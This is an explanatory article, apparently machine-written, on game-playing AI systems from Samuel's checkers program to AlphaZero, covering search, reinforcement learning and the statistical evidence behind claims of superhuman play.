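# AI systems that outperform humans in games and in applied tasks such as dogfighting and fusion control

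## What it means for a machine to outperform people

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence have matched their programs against people at tasks with fixed rules and a clear measure of success. They began with board games and later moved to video games, flying and laboratory control. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professional players of the board game Go, by four games to one. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away. In 2020 a program beat an experienced fighter pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight. In 2022 researchers reported that a neural network had controlled the hot plasma inside a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds plasma with magnetic fields for fusion research. The magnets need adjusting thousands of times a second, which no one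 can do by hand, so the natural comparison was with the laboratory's existing control software.

A system is superhuman if it performs better than the best human players or operators under the stated conditions of a test. There is a strong case for calling the Go program superhuman. The case is weaker for the dogfight program, which beat one pilot in one simulator, and the term does not fit the plasma controller. All three were narrow systems, built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Superhuman performance is different from general capability, which is the ability to do many different tasks, including new ones, without rebuilding or retraining for each.

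### Learning and search in a small game

Most of these systems learned their task instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote case by case. Connect Four is a small enough game to show how a system can learn. Two players take turns dropping discs into an upright board seven columns wide and six cells high. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column, and the first player to get four of their own discs in a line wins.

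A program that plays this game needs a rule for choosing a column, which researchers call a policy. The policy maps what the system observes (here, where the discs lie) to what it does (here, which column it picks). It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, that outputs a probability for each column. Many programs also have a value function, which estimates the expected result from a position. A value near +1 means that the player to move will probably win, and a value near −1 means that player will probably lose.

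Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program starts with random numbers in its network and plays badly. At the end of each game it receives a reward, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Nobody labels the good moves, which makes the method widely applicable but also rather inefficient, since it is hard to tell from one number at the end of a forty-move game which move mattered. It takes thousands of games to separate the good moves from the bad ones that happened to accompany them. The program must also keep trying moves that look poor, in case it has underestimated one.

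Few people would play the thousands of games that training requires. In self-play, the program instead trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. But a copy shares the program's blind spots. If neither side can exploit a certain mistake, the mistake wins games, and training reinforces it.

The program can also look ahead before it moves, which is called tree search. In the classical form, minimax, it considers each of its moves, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on, then picks the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent always replies as well as possible. With seven columns, there are 2,401 possible sequences after four moves and about 282 million after ten, so most programs stop at some depth and evaluate the position there instead of searching to the end of the game. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples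 lines of play and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. It worked much better than minimax in Go, though Plaat describes how strange it seemed to researchers who had grown up with minimax, since the search can skip a harmless-looking move that hides a deep attack.

AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, combines a policy, a value function and search in a loop. The search uses the policy to choose which moves to examine and the value function to evaluate the positions it reaches. AlphaZero then trains the policy towards the moves that the search examined most, and trains the value function on the results of the games.

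In software, the rules of Connect Four describe everything that can happen, so a program that plays well in its own practice games faces exactly the same game against a person. If a robot arm had to drop real discs into a real frame, its designers would probably train it in a simulator first, because simulated discs are free and fall quickly. But a real disc can stick, the camera can misread a colour in poor light, and the arm can arrive a few millimetres off. This difference between a simulator and the physical world is called the simulation-to-reality gap, and it can cause a policy that succeeds in the simulator to fail outside it. The gap is much wider for aircraft and plasmas than for a toy, since the simulator only approximates the physics.

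### Five claims that people run together

Reports that a machine has "beaten humans" may mean any of the following.

1. The system beat one expert.
2. It beat the champion.
3. It stands above all rated players.
4. It plays perfectly.
5. It beat an existing machine or an earlier design.

Matching an expert, beating a champion and beating all human players are different claims that need different evidence. *Leveling the Playing Field*, a 2019 survey by Canaan, Salge and colleagues, includes an example relevant to each. The backgammon program TD-Gammon played over a hundred games against leading players between 1991 and 1992, and its last version lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. That is good evidence of near-parity with one expert. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the reigning champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, a year after an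 earlier version had lost to him 4–2. In April 2019 OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2 also beat the world champions, but that did not show it could beat everyone. When the company then opened it to the public for four days, it won 99.4% of its competitive games but lost ten in a row to one human team.

Perfect play means choosing an optimal move in every legal position. It is measured against the game itself, so defeating any number of champions cannot establish it. Perfect play also does not guarantee the best results against ordinary opponents. The online tutorial *Tic-Tac-Toe* points out that minimax plays the same way against every opponent and cannot exploit a weaker player's mistakes. In a game that ends in a draw with best play on both sides, a perfect player may draw against opponents it could have beaten by setting traps.

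A win over an existing machine is evidence that a system outperforms people only if that machine already outplayed them. AlphaZero, for example, beat the top chess programs, which were already better than people. Engineering often involves no comparison with people, and a better controller or design may be worth a lot of money without one.

### Strong play that falls short of perfect play

Connect Four is one of the few games people play for which we can measure how far a player falls short of perfect play. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed a table that covers every position. The program worked out which positions can arise after one disc, two discs and so on up to 42, and then worked backwards from the finished games. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It is drawn if no move wins but at least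 one draws, and otherwise it is lost. The table took 47 hours to compute on a single processor core and fills 89.6 gigabytes. Böck used it to confirm that the starting player can force a win by opening in the centre, though the best defence delays the win until the 41st disc.

A program that learns by self-play can still fall short of perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and checked their moves against an exact solver. All 60 self-play games contained at least one error, and the first came, on average, at about the second move. The agents chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time, but this fell to 59% in positions reached by random moves.

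The solver scores speed as well as outcome, so a move that wins slowly counts as an error if a faster win exists. One sample game lasted 39 moves and contained eight errors. Three of them only delayed a win or hastened a loss, but the other five changed the theoretical result. The first of these five was the opening disc, which turned a won game into a lost one. Because the opponent was a copy of the same network, it failed to keep the advantage, and the player who had opened with a losing move won. Of the 814 positions that the solver scored as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win 117. Such games train the value function on misleading results, which is a plausible reason why self-play stops improving before it reaches perfect play, although the experiment does not isolate it as the cause.

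Kong and colleagues also used Chomp, a game played on a rectangular grid. A player picks a square and removes it and everything below it and to its right, and whoever must take the poisoned corner loses. A simple strategy wins on square boards. The player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies the opponent's moves on the other arm. In sample games on square boards, the agent found this strategy and made no mistakes. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, where the strategy fails, 60.9% and 47.4% of its moves were optimal, respectively.

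The researchers then added the solver's correct moves to the training signal. On the 10×11 board, the agent played all 60 games without an error. From random positions on the same board, however, it found an optimal move in only 29 of 35 cases. An agent can thus make no mistakes in its own games and still fail to play optimally from every legal position. In Connect Four, adding the solver's moves raised the share of optimal moves to 84.9%, but the agent still played no perfect game.

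This study provides limited evidence about superhuman programs. Kong and colleagues report no games against people or other programs, so "strong" is their own description of these agents. The study covers two small games, and training was modest, at 20 rounds of 700 games for Connect Four. It does show that an agent can have a healthy-looking learning curve and make plausible, often excellent moves, yet still blunder on the first move. No table exists to expose such errors in chess and Go, so they may be present but undetected, which is a reason for caution about the word "perfect".

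### Ratings and short matches

For the claim that a system stands above all rated players, the usual instrument is the Elo rating, which the physics professor Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference D between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score E, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1, so E = 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.909, or about 91%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and equal ratings give 50%.

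The prediction is decent but not exact. *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the International Chess Federation (FIDE), describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables FIDE uses in practice. FIDE's regulations (2023) give an expected score of 92% for a 400-point lead, but real favourites do slightly worse. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, examined 1.54 million rated games, and in the 836 with a gap of exactly 400 points, the higher-rated players scored 88.2%.

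A rating also has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it. A chess program that has played only other programs may have a very high rating, but that rating can't be compared with human ratings until the program has played someone in the human pool or shares an opponent with someone in it. Even then, a very large lead over every living player is largely an extrapolation, because people rated that far below a program almost never win or draw against it.

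Many of the famous contests were far too short to support a rating. Suppose that a program has a true chance p of winning each game against a certain opponent, and that the games are independent. Its chance of winning five in a row is p⁵. For evenly matched players this is 1 in 32, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation of a 5–0 score. Setting p⁵ = 0.05 gives p = 0.549, so by the customary standard (a one-sided 95% bound) a 5–0 sweep rules out only true win rates below about 55%, which is a lead of some 35 Elo points. The program may have been much better than that, but five games are too few to tell. To establish a 91% win rate by the same standard, it would have to win 32 games in a row.

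A single loss weakens the evidence a great deal. For AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 34%, so the match alone does not rule out that Lee was the better player. Showing that AlphaGo was stronger also requires evidence from its other games.

Treating the games as independent is also generous, because a person who plays the same program five times in an afternoon gets tired or discouraged, or learns from the earlier games. The bound applies only to that person. Fifty games against one pilot would give a close estimate of the program's win rate against that pilot, but not against other pilots.

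### How to read a claim

A system can legitimately be compared with a world champion, a strong amateur, last year's software or a human-made blueprint, but these comparisons support different claims from the list above.

A comparison between machines and people also depends on whether both sides had the same information and physical limits. Canaan and colleagues divide fairness into seven dimensions. Two of them, input and output, concern what each side can perceive and how fast and precisely it can act. The others are experience, prior knowledge, computing power, psychological strain and common sense. In contests between people, organisers regulate input and output, with weight classes and bans on certain aids, and treat most of the rest, such as a chess player's strong nerves, as part of skill. The survey concludes that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent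 to a flesh-and-blood human. That seems right, and it shows why complete fairness is the wrong standard. Reactions faster than any person's spoil a test of strategy, but they may be the main reason to use an automated controller for a real machine. A claim that a machine outperforms people should therefore be judged by whether such an advantage explains the win and whether those making the claim disclose it.

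Some developers do try to give both sides equal conditions. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) delayed its program's actions by an average of 230 milliseconds, the typical reaction time of professional players of the game, and gave both sides the same character and skills. Three versions of the program then played blind matches against professionals and scored 2–0, 1–2 and 0–2. These matches were so short that the scores prove almost nothing. Judging such a result therefore also requires checking the number of trials and any practice games or failed attempts that the headline score leaves out.

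Finally, the score depends on who controlled the test. Kasparov complained that he should have had access to Deep Blue's earlier games before the match, while IBM's team could study a career's worth of his. A developer who picks the opponent, the rules, the version of the program and when to stop can get a flattering score without being dishonest. The score is stronger evidence if an outsider set the terms beforehand and published every game.

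## Checkers, backgammon, chess and Atari, 1952–2015

Early AI researchers expected chess to reveal how people think. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1957, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a machine to beat the reigning champion in a match, and by then many researchers doubted that the machine had much to do with human thought.

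### Searching without looking at everything

Most early programs used minimax search, which assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply. Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer but examines fewer positions. Several researchers, including Newell and Simon, invented it independently.

Suppose a program has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each. A formula called an evaluation function scores each resulting position, and higher scores are better for the program.

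| Program's move | Scores after each reply, in the order searched | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, then 6 and 9 (both skipped) | at most 2 |
| C | 6, 4, 7 | 4 |

After move A, the opponent will choose the reply that scores 3, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so the opponent can hold the program to 2 or less after B. Since A already guarantees 3, the program drops B without scoring the other two replies. It then scores all the replies to C, finds that C is worth 4, and plays it, having scored seven positions instead of nine.

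The saving grows quickly with depth. If every position offers b moves and the program looks d moves ahead, plain minimax examines about b^d positions. In the best case, alpha-beta examines only about b^(d/2), as Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues explain in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007). With 30 moves per position and a depth of six, alpha-beta then examines about 27,000 positions instead of 729 million. The best case depends on trying strong moves first. If the program had started with the replies to B that score 9 and 6, it would have saved nothing.

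### Samuel's checkers program

By 1952, Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, had a checkers program running, and by 1955 he had a version that learned. As Samuel described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the program searched at least three moves ahead, and further when captures were pending. It scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. Samuel fixed the weight for pieces, and the program chose 16 other features from his list of 38 and set their weights.

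The checkers program adjusted its weights by comparing its score for a position with the score that its search produced one move later. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. It played against a copy whose weights stayed fixed during each game, and the copy received the new weights when they proved better. After three defeats, the program set its largest weight to zero, a crude way to escape from a bad set of weights.

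After 28 practice games, Samuel's checkers program was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player", though it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel reported that a computer could learn in eight to ten hours to play better than its programmer.

Samuel's checkers program soon had a better reputation than its results justified. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* points out that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966. Nealey turned a drawn position into a lost one by moving the last piece that guarded his back row. The program then blundered, but he missed the chance to draw. Nealey won a six-game rematch by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight games against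 the two players contesting the world championship. Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it was still unable to outplay masters.

Even so, many people came to believe that computers had solved checkers, and researchers largely ignored the game for 25 years. In 1992 an official at Canada's main science funding agency, explaining why it had rejected a proposal to study checkers, asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

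### TD-Gammon and learning from the next guess

Deep search is impractical in backgammon because of the dice. Each turn has 21 possible dice combinations, with about 20 legal moves for each, so every extra step of look-ahead multiplies the number of positions by several hundred. Gerald Tesauro of IBM therefore concentrated on the value function, which estimates the result of a game. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned this function by playing against itself.

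Its training method, temporal-difference learning, is a more precise form of Samuel's idea. The network does not wait until the end of the game to correct an estimate. It moves each estimate towards the next one, which comes from a position closer to the result:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here w is a weight in the network and Y(t) is the estimate for position t. The learning rate α controls the size of each correction. The gradient ∇Y(k) is the rate at which the estimate for position k changes with the weight. The number λ, from 0 to 1, determines how far back the correction reaches.

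For example, a single weight might start at 0.300, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. The network puts White's chance of winning at 0.50 in the second position and 0.60 in the third, a difference of 0.10. If the gradients are 0.4 for the first position and 0.2 for the second, their weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the weight increases by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.004 to 0.304. This slightly raises the estimates for both earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so the network's estimates are ultimately based on real results.

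The network began with random weights, and its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 for people, but it learned basic tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a version given only the positions of the pieces matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added the hand-designed features from Neurogammon, so the versions that played leading experts did not learn entirely from scratch.

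TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games to leading players, or about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 then lost to Bill Robertie by one point. TD-Gammon was close to the best human players on these results, but not superhuman. Experts who studied its moves were more impressed. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, thought its judgement of positions was far better than his own, and that people kept an edge only in some technical situations where they could calculate the right move.

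TD-Gammon also changed how people played backgammon. For thirty years, experts had played certain opening rolls by slotting, which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of gaining a strong point. TD-Gammon chose a safer move, and its choice was supported by rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice. The rollouts relied on TD-Gammon's own play, so they were not independent evidence, but players who tried the safer move won tournaments with it, and slotting almost disappeared.

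Researchers hoped to repeat this success in chess and Go. Tesauro warned that the dice had probably helped, because they forced the program to explore positions it would not have chosen. In a game without chance, self-play may cover only a narrow range of positions, which makes blind spots more likely.

### Chinook and the solution of checkers

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989 to beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost no more than a handful of games in forty years. Chinook combined alpha-beta search with an evaluation function, a library of openings and a database of endings. The group tuned the evaluation weights by hand, which worked better than its attempts to set them automatically.

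Tinsley won his 1992 match against Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. For the 1994 rematch, the group had a faster computer and a much larger opening library, which it had kept hidden in earlier games. It also altered the program's settings, so Tinsley's study of its earlier games probably helped him little. The first six games were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of ill health and died of cancer the following year. Chinook took the title by forfeit, so the match did not establish which was the better player. The program went on to beat Don Lafferty, perhaps the strongest remaining player, by one win to none, with 31 draws. Its rating of 2712 was 80 points above the best living person's, which is a reasonable basis for calling it superhuman.

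In 2007 Schaeffer and colleagues announced that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They had worked backwards from the end of the game to find whether each of the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces was a win, loss or draw. They had also searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions.

Pruning made the proof feasible by reducing the number of positions examined to roughly 10¹⁴ out of some 5 × 10²⁰. For example, one of Black's opening moves allows White a reply that leads to a draw. To show that this opening is a draw, the researchers had to establish only that White's six other replies were no better for White, not whether any of them lost.

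The result is a weak solution. It gives a strategy that never loses from the starting position, so even Tinsley could not have beaten it. The checkers proof does not cover every position, unlike Böck's table for Connect Four, which is a strong solution. It therefore may not show how to win after an opponent makes a losing mistake.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of a student project at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, an article from the time of the match, reports that an early version used a custom chip to examine 50,000 positions a second. By the 1996 match against Kasparov, the system examined 50 to 100 million a second, according to HackerNoon's *Machines That Play (Deep Blue)*, and in 1997 it averaged 200 million. The 1997 machine had 480 chess chips, each of which could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, according to Hsu (1999),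 *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. Together the chips could have examined about a billion positions a second, but it is hard to divide an alpha-beta search among many processors without wasting some of their time.

Hsu, who designed the chips, says speed was secondary to fitting everything onto one chip. The evaluation function was built into the hardware, and its designers aimed to include every consideration found in chess books, along with corrections for known weaknesses of computers. People therefore supplied much of the chess knowledge, which the machine applied to an enormous number of positions.

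Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 with three wins, one loss and two draws. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch with two wins, one loss and three draws. If both sides had been equally likely to win each decisive game, Deep Blue would have had a 50% chance of winning at least two of the three, so the rematch could not show which was stronger.

The rematch also ended in a dispute. In the second game, Deep Blue declined a chance to win material and made a quiet move that Kasparov thought no computer would choose. He resigned in a position that analysts soon judged to be drawn, and later suggested that a person had intervened. IBM denied this. It did not hand over the machine's logs when he asked for them, though it published them later, and it refused another match. The rules had allowed IBM's team to adjust the program between games. Nobody has produced good evidence of cheating, but another match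 under independent control would have been a much better test than the logs of which player was stronger.

Many experts concluded that the machine had won the match by searching, without any real understanding of chess. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, noted that it examined 200 million positions a second to Kasparov's two, and admired the human champions for holding out so long. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, complained that the field had treated chess as a sport, as if geneticists had bred fruit flies for races. Woolsey had earlier praised the backgammon program TD-Gammon for its judgement, while describing chess computers as dumb machines that calculated quickly.

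This reaction seems right about the hope of 1958, since Deep Blue's success explained little about how Kasparov could compete while examining so few positions. But it undervalues what researchers learned about search. Schaeffer and colleagues write that game programs' main contribution to the field was perhaps the discovery that heavy search can do well with little specialised knowledge, and they note that this approach was later used in planning and bioinformatics.

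### Atari games from pixels

Before 2013, according to Plaat, most researchers considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games. That year DeepMind presented a network that learned to play video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, and in 2015 it reported results for 49 games. The network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), received shrunken grey versions of the four most recent screen images, because a single image would not show which way a ball was moving. It also received the score, but no description of the rules or of the objects on the screen.

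For each joystick action, the network estimated the total future reward, known as the action's Q-value. Training moved this estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If an action earns 1 point, γ is 0.99 and the best next action has a value of 10, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. As in TD-Gammon, the network learned from its own later estimates. Successive screens are so similar that training on them in order tends to be unstable, so DQN stored its experience and trained on random samples from it. It also calculated the targets with an older copy of the network, so that the targets didn't shift at every step.

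DeepMind compared DQN with one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played without sound. It set random play at 0% and the tester's average score at 100%. DQN scored at least 75%, which DeepMind treated as comparable to a person, in 29 of the 49 games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it scored about 1,300%. But the tester was not a record holder, so these figures do not show that DQN was superhuman.

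DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The player must climb down ladders and jump over a skull to fetch a key before earning any points. DQN explored mainly by pressing buttons at random, which almost never produced the whole sequence, so it had no reward to learn from.

DQN also needed far more practice than a person. It trained on about 38 days' worth of play for each game, roughly 450 times the tester's two hours. The comparison is a little unfair to the program, because the tester already knew what ladders and keys were for, while DQN had to learn this from the score alone.

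DeepMind used the same design and settings for all 49 games, which made the method much more general than Deep Blue's. It still had to train a separate network for each game, so each trained player could play only one. Researchers later found that such players often fail after small changes to a game. What most surprised researchers was that a neural network could learn to play from raw images. Within about two years, DeepMind had combined deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaGo.

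## AlphaGo and its successors, 2015–2020

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid. They capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and each tries to control more of the board. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) report in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. These figures imply about 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in Go and 10¹²⁴ in chess.

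The methods that had worked in chess worked poorly in Go, partly because Go is larger but also because its positions are harder to evaluate. No program searches all of either game, so programs have to estimate which side is ahead. In chess, counting the pieces gives a decent first guess. In Go all the stones are alike, and a stone's worth depends on whether the group around it will survive, which may not become clear until many moves later. Nobody had found a quick formula that captured this, and many researchers doubted that one existed.

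Monte Carlo tree search offered a way around the problem. The program scores a position by averaging the results of many rollouts, which in Go are quick games with partly random moves, instead of using a formula. By 2015 the best programs of this kind played like strong amateurs, and Plaat writes that they had stayed at about that level for years. AlphaGo won a private match against a professional in October 2015, at least a decade earlier than experts had expected.

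### How AlphaGo learned and searched

DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On new positions, the network's first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network. DeepMind also trained a much cruder policy for rollouts. It matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it picked a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

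A network that imitates people also learns to imitate their mistakes. In the second stage, DeepMind therefore made a copy of the network and improved it by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions, so that it would not specialise in beating a single opponent. After each game, training changed every weight ρ in the network according to this rule:

change in ρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the network assigned to move a in position s, and z is +1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if that player lost. The winner's moves therefore became more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations before each move.

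The third stage produced a value network, which estimates the winner from the position alone. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new games. One evaluation by this network was almost as accurate as a set of rollouts played with the improved policy, and used 15,000 times less computation.

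During a game, AlphaGo used these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and moves down a tree of possible continuations. At every step it follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, and P is the probability that the policy network gives it. The visits are the number of times the search has tried the move, and the total is the sum of visits to all the moves available in that position. The constant c controls how much the search explores.

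Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, so the square root is 10. Move A has a Q of 0.55, a P of 0.40 and 60 visits. Move B has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.05 and 3 visits.

- Move A: 0.55 + 0.40 × 10/61 = 0.616
- Move B: 0.50 + 0.05 × 10/4 = 0.625

The search tries B next, even though B has the lower average and the policy network gives it a much lower probability. If the new simulation returns 0.50 again, B's score drops to about 0.60 and the search goes back to A. If it returns 0.90, B's average rises to 0.60 and its score to 0.70, so the search visits B again. The search therefore runs an occasional single simulation of a rarely tried move, and simulates it more often only if the results are good.

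When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, AlphaGo can add it and use the policy network to set P for each move there. It evaluates the position with the value network and with a rollout, and averages the two results. It then updates Q and the visit count for every move along the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

AlphaGo's search used the policy network trained to imitate human games to choose which moves to examine, because this worked better than using the stronger network from the second stage. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The stronger network's games still provided the best training data for the value network.

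### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs, even after giving it four free moves at the start. AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, who was ranked 2 dan on a professional scale that goes up to 9. For this match, DeepMind used a version distributed across 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. AlphaGo won 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its chess match against Kasparov.

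In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul. Lee had won 18 international titles and was one of the best players in the world, well above Fan Hui's level. They played five games, with two hours of thinking time for each player, for a prize of one million dollars. By then DeepMind had made the program much stronger, so anyone who prepared by studying the games against Fan Hui was studying a weaker opponent. DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee 595 Elo points above the version that beat Fan Hui, which implies an expected score of about 97% for the newer version against the older one.

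AlphaGo won the first three games. The second became famous for its 37th move, a shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an account by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research. Silver recalls that players learn to make shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made this one on the fifth. Some of those watching thought that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the match to staff paused, then tried to work out the reason for the move.

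Silver says the move won the game and calls it a clear example of creativity. He is not a neutral judge, but professional players were also surprised by the move, and some later adopted ideas from AlphaGo's play. The selection rule helps explain how a program trained on human games could find such a move. The policy network presumably gave it a low probability, since people rarely played it. But a few simulations would have been enough to produce good results, and the search would then have kept returning to the move.

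Lee won the fourth game after wedging a stone into the centre of the board with his 78th move. AlphaGo replied badly, and its position soon collapsed. The same rule could explain how AlphaGo missed the danger. If the policy network gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, the move's bonus is only 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 even after 10,000 visits to the position, so the search may barely explore it. AlphaGo won the fifth game and the match, 4–1.

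As the first section showed, a 4–1 score is not enough to establish that AlphaGo was the better player. Stronger evidence came in January 2017, when a new version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 anonymous online games it played against leading professionals. If its chance of winning was the same in every game, 60 straight wins rule out a chance below about 95% by the standard used earlier. Later that year, AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0, according to a University of Alberta course timeline. Together these results are good evidence that AlphaGo was superhuman at Go, although people later found ways to beat other superhuman Go programs.

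### AlphaGo Zero: learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its design, which also dropped the rollouts and the hand-designed descriptions of the board. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. It took as input only the current and recent positions of the stones, and it produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the winner.

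Starting from random weights, the network learned from its own search, in the same loop that AlphaZero later used. Before each move of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations. The share of visits that each move received is usually a better guide to good play than the network's own probabilities, because it includes the results of looking ahead. Training therefore adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

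loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's estimate v with the actual result z. The second compares its move probabilities p with the visit shares π, summed over all moves. The last term discourages large weights. Suppose the search divided its visits among three moves in the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the network gave them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second term would be 0.99, and would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares. As the network learns to predict the search, it improves the next search, and the cycle repeats.

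After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same two-hour limit, and won 100–0. It used four of Google's specialised chips (TPUs), while the older program used 48. AlphaGo Zero had rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, and it came to prefer some new ones. Unlike human beginners, who study ladders (long chains of forced captures) early, it had trouble with them until late in training.

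The 100–0 score is weaker evidence against training on human data than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. They also trained a network of the new design to imitate human moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in playing strength within 24 hours. This shows that self-play can surpass imitation, but it doesn't show that starting self-play from human games would be a mistake.

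AlphaGo Master is a better comparison, since it used much the same algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89 games to 11. Human data were unnecessary, at least for a developer with enough computing power to generate that many games.

Search remained essential during play. The final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. Without search, when its network simply played the move it gave the highest probability, the rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui.

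### AlphaZero: the same algorithm in three games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which played Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go and made use of the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero did not use it. AlphaZero also estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws. DeepMind used the same settings for all three games, except that it scaled the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves.

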